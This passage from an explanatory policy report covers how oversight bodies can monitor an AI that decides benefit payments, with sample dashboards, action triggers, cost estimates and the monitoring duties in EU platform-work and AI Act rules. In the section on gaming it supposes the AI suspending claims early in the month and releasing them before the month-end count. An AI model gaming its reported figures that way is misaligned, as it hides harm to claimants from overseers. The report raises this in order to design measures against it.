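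The geometric mean is zero if a single household has no income. Analysts often replace the zero with a small number, but with five households, choosing £10 instead of £1 would raise the result by 58%. The geometric mean is also hard to explain to a legislature.

The Alkire–Foster score needs data on every problem for the same households, so an agency can't build it from separate totals for each problem. Like CEMI, it depends on thresholds, which can steer effort towards the wrong people. Small gives the example of a customer whose outages fall from ten to five, which leaves CEMI-4 unchanged. A company that wants a better score would focus on customers just over the threshold. Similarly, the benefits agency could bring D below the threshold by solving one of two problems, which would be easier than solving two of E's three.

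A count of the worst-served households still seems the best headline figure for the payments agency, preferably at two or three thresholds, which make it harder to ignore the worst cases. A tail average is a useful check on how badly off those households are.

### A one-page report for the payments agency

In the spring example, the AI suspended 1,000 claims in February and the index stayed at 2%. Suppose all the suspended households had irregular earnings and were owed money. Staff recheck 2,000 of the 100,000 households due a payment, including 500 of the 5,000 irregular earners, and weight the results to match the caseload. The oversight body's page for February might show these figures, with 95% intervals in brackets.

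| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| **Total:** wrong payments as a share of payments made (limit 3%) | 2.0% | 2.0% (1.3–2.7%) |
| **Total:** households paid wrongly or not at all | 2.0% | 3.0% (2.3–3.7%) |
| **Worst group:** irregular earners paid wrongly or not at all | 2% | 22% (18–25%) |
| All other households paid wrongly or not at all | 2% | 2% (1.4–2.8%) |
| **Worst-served count:** irregular earners who missed a rent payment | 8% | 9% (7–12%) |
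| **Within-person volatility:** median CV of irregular earners' income, past 12 months | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| **Left the count:** suspended / closed or withdrawn | 0 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 |
| **Rechecks:** finished / problems found | 2,000 / 40 | 2,000 / 138 |
| **Not known** | People who gave up before applying | The same, and how many suspended households will get back pay |

The first row, the old dashboard, shows no change. The third row shows that more than one in five irregular earners got the wrong amount or nothing. In a real report, the page would list perhaps the five worst groups, with the number of cases behind each figure.

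Rent arrears and volatility have hardly moved. Families can cover one missed payment from savings, and a twelve-month measure changes slowly. These figures would show whether the harm lasted, but an oversight body that waited for them would act too late.

The last row matters because a blank space on a dashboard looks like good news. If nobody has counted the people who abandon the application form, the page should list this gap every month until somebody counts them.

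### Triggers, names and deadlines

The oversight body should set its thresholds for action before it sees the numbers, because people can easily dismiss a bad figure as a blip once it arrives. The thresholds below are invented, and a real agency would base its own on past data and the harm a delay would do.

| Trigger | Who responds | First deadline | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments exceed 3% | Chief executive | 10 working days | Explain the cause and publish a plan |
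| The whole interval for a named group is above 5% | Head of payments | 5 working days | Check the files, and move the group to caseworkers if the cause is still unknown after 10 days |
| More than 500 suspensions in a month | Head of payments | 10 working days | Settle each claim or make a provisional payment |
| A CUSUM chart raises an alarm | Monitoring team | 1 month | Recheck more cases from that group |
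| A figure is missing, or its definition has changed without notice | Oversight body | Next meeting | Treat the limit as breached |

February's report sets off the second and third triggers. Under the old dashboard, nothing would have happened until May, when the index jumped above 3%. If caseworkers had cleared the suspended claims by the start of March and kept up with new ones, 2,000 more households would have been paid in March and 3,000 more in April.

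Switching the whole AI off should rarely be the first response. If the agency no longer has enough caseworkers, a shutdown could leave 100,000 households waiting. Moving one group's cases back to staff is safer, but it works only if the agency keeps enough trained people to handle them. The oversight body should test that before a transfer is needed.

### Alarm fatigue, gaming and cost

People stop taking alarms seriously when most of them are false. The agency should set its thresholds so that staff can investigate every alarm and log what they find. If nearly all the alarms for a group are false, the oversight body can raise the threshold openly, which is much better than staff quietly learning to ignore the alarms.

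Triggers also give the agency a reason to manipulate the figures. If the report counts only how many claims are under suspension on the last day of the month, the AI could suspend claims on the 2nd and release them on the 30th. Counting the days that households spend unpaid would prevent this. The agency could also move struggling households into a larger group or change what counts as irregular earnings. The oversight body should control the definitions and fix each household's group at the start of the year. When a definition changes, it should publish results under both the old and new versions for a year.

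If a recheck takes two hours and an hour of staff time costs £30, then 2,000 rechecks cost £120,000 a month. At an average payment of £600, the agency pays out £60 million a month, so the rechecks cost 0.2% of its payments. An agency a tenth of the size would need about as many rechecks for the same precision, and they would cost 2% of its payments. It could reasonably check fewer cases and combine the results from several months. Electricity companies face a different cost, because they have to link outage records to individual customers to calculate CEMI and CELID. Small advises them to track the numbers before anyone sets targets.

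### Disputes over which groups count

No formula can choose the groups. An agency may say that a proposed group is too small or too costly to identify, and campaigners may suspect that it prefers not to look. One workable rule is to let anyone propose a group, require the oversight body to publish its reasons if it refuses, and review the list every year. Groups should stay on the list for several years even if their results improve, because a later decline could otherwise go unnoticed.

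People will also disagree about what a gap means. Power lines in remote areas are harder to reach and more exposed to storms, so equal service could be very expensive, and the same money might prevent more outages in a town. People with irregular earnings are also harder to pay correctly. An oversight body can accept some difference for such reasons, but it should state how large a difference it accepts and why, and set the trigger at that level.

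### What the EU's platform work rules require

Two EU laws require some monitoring of this kind, though neither binds an agency in Britain. The first, the Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), covers companies that organise work through apps. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries tagged in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

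About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so many of these people can't yet rely on the new rights. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

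Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect workers, including, where applicable, their working conditions and equal treatment. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and send them the results, which national authorities can also request. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or stopping its use.

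The directive doesn't expressly require results by group. A platform could hardly assess equal treatment without comparing groups, but the directive doesn't specify which groups to compare, which measures to use or how large a gap is too large. Two years is also a long time, because the system can change overnight.

The regular figures are even less revealing. Article 17 requires platforms to report how many people work through them, by activity level and employment status. Authorities and workers' representatives can also ask for average weekly hours and average income, but only for people who work regularly. Uber drivers' average share of fares stayed the same while most drivers fell below it, and an average income could hide a similar divergence. The directive lets authorities and representatives ask for further details, so they could request medians or the number of people earning below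 a threshold, though a platform might dispute having to supply them.

Another article could make group comparisons harder because it bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer workers' ethnicity, disability, health and several other traits from personal data. A platform that guessed ethnicity from surnames to test for bias might break this rule, depending on whether the test counts as part of such a system. Asking workers their ethnicity in a voluntary survey looks safer. Workers can also have their data sent directly to a third party, which should make it easier to build a panel like the one in the Uber study.

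### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI that decides on public benefits and much of the AI that manages workers. Most of those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the rules apply generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly.

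Article 72 requires the provider, meaning the company or agency that develops a high-risk system, to monitor it after launch under a written plan. The start date is less clear. The 2026 regulation describes its delay as covering three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

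Article 72 doesn't expressly require results by group either, though other parts of the Act come closer. Providers of high-risk systems must have ways to detect and correct bias, which in practice means comparing groups. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires their technical documentation to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. But a provider can write that document before launch, and it wouldn't show how those groups fare a year later.

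The 2026 regulation makes some group comparisons easier. It allows organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that develop them, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. No other party may access it, which could complicate having a separate body analyse it. The regulation states that this permission does not oblige organisations that only use a high-risk system to look for bias.

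The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template. If the template has a place for results by group, many providers will probably report them, even though Article 72 doesn't require it.
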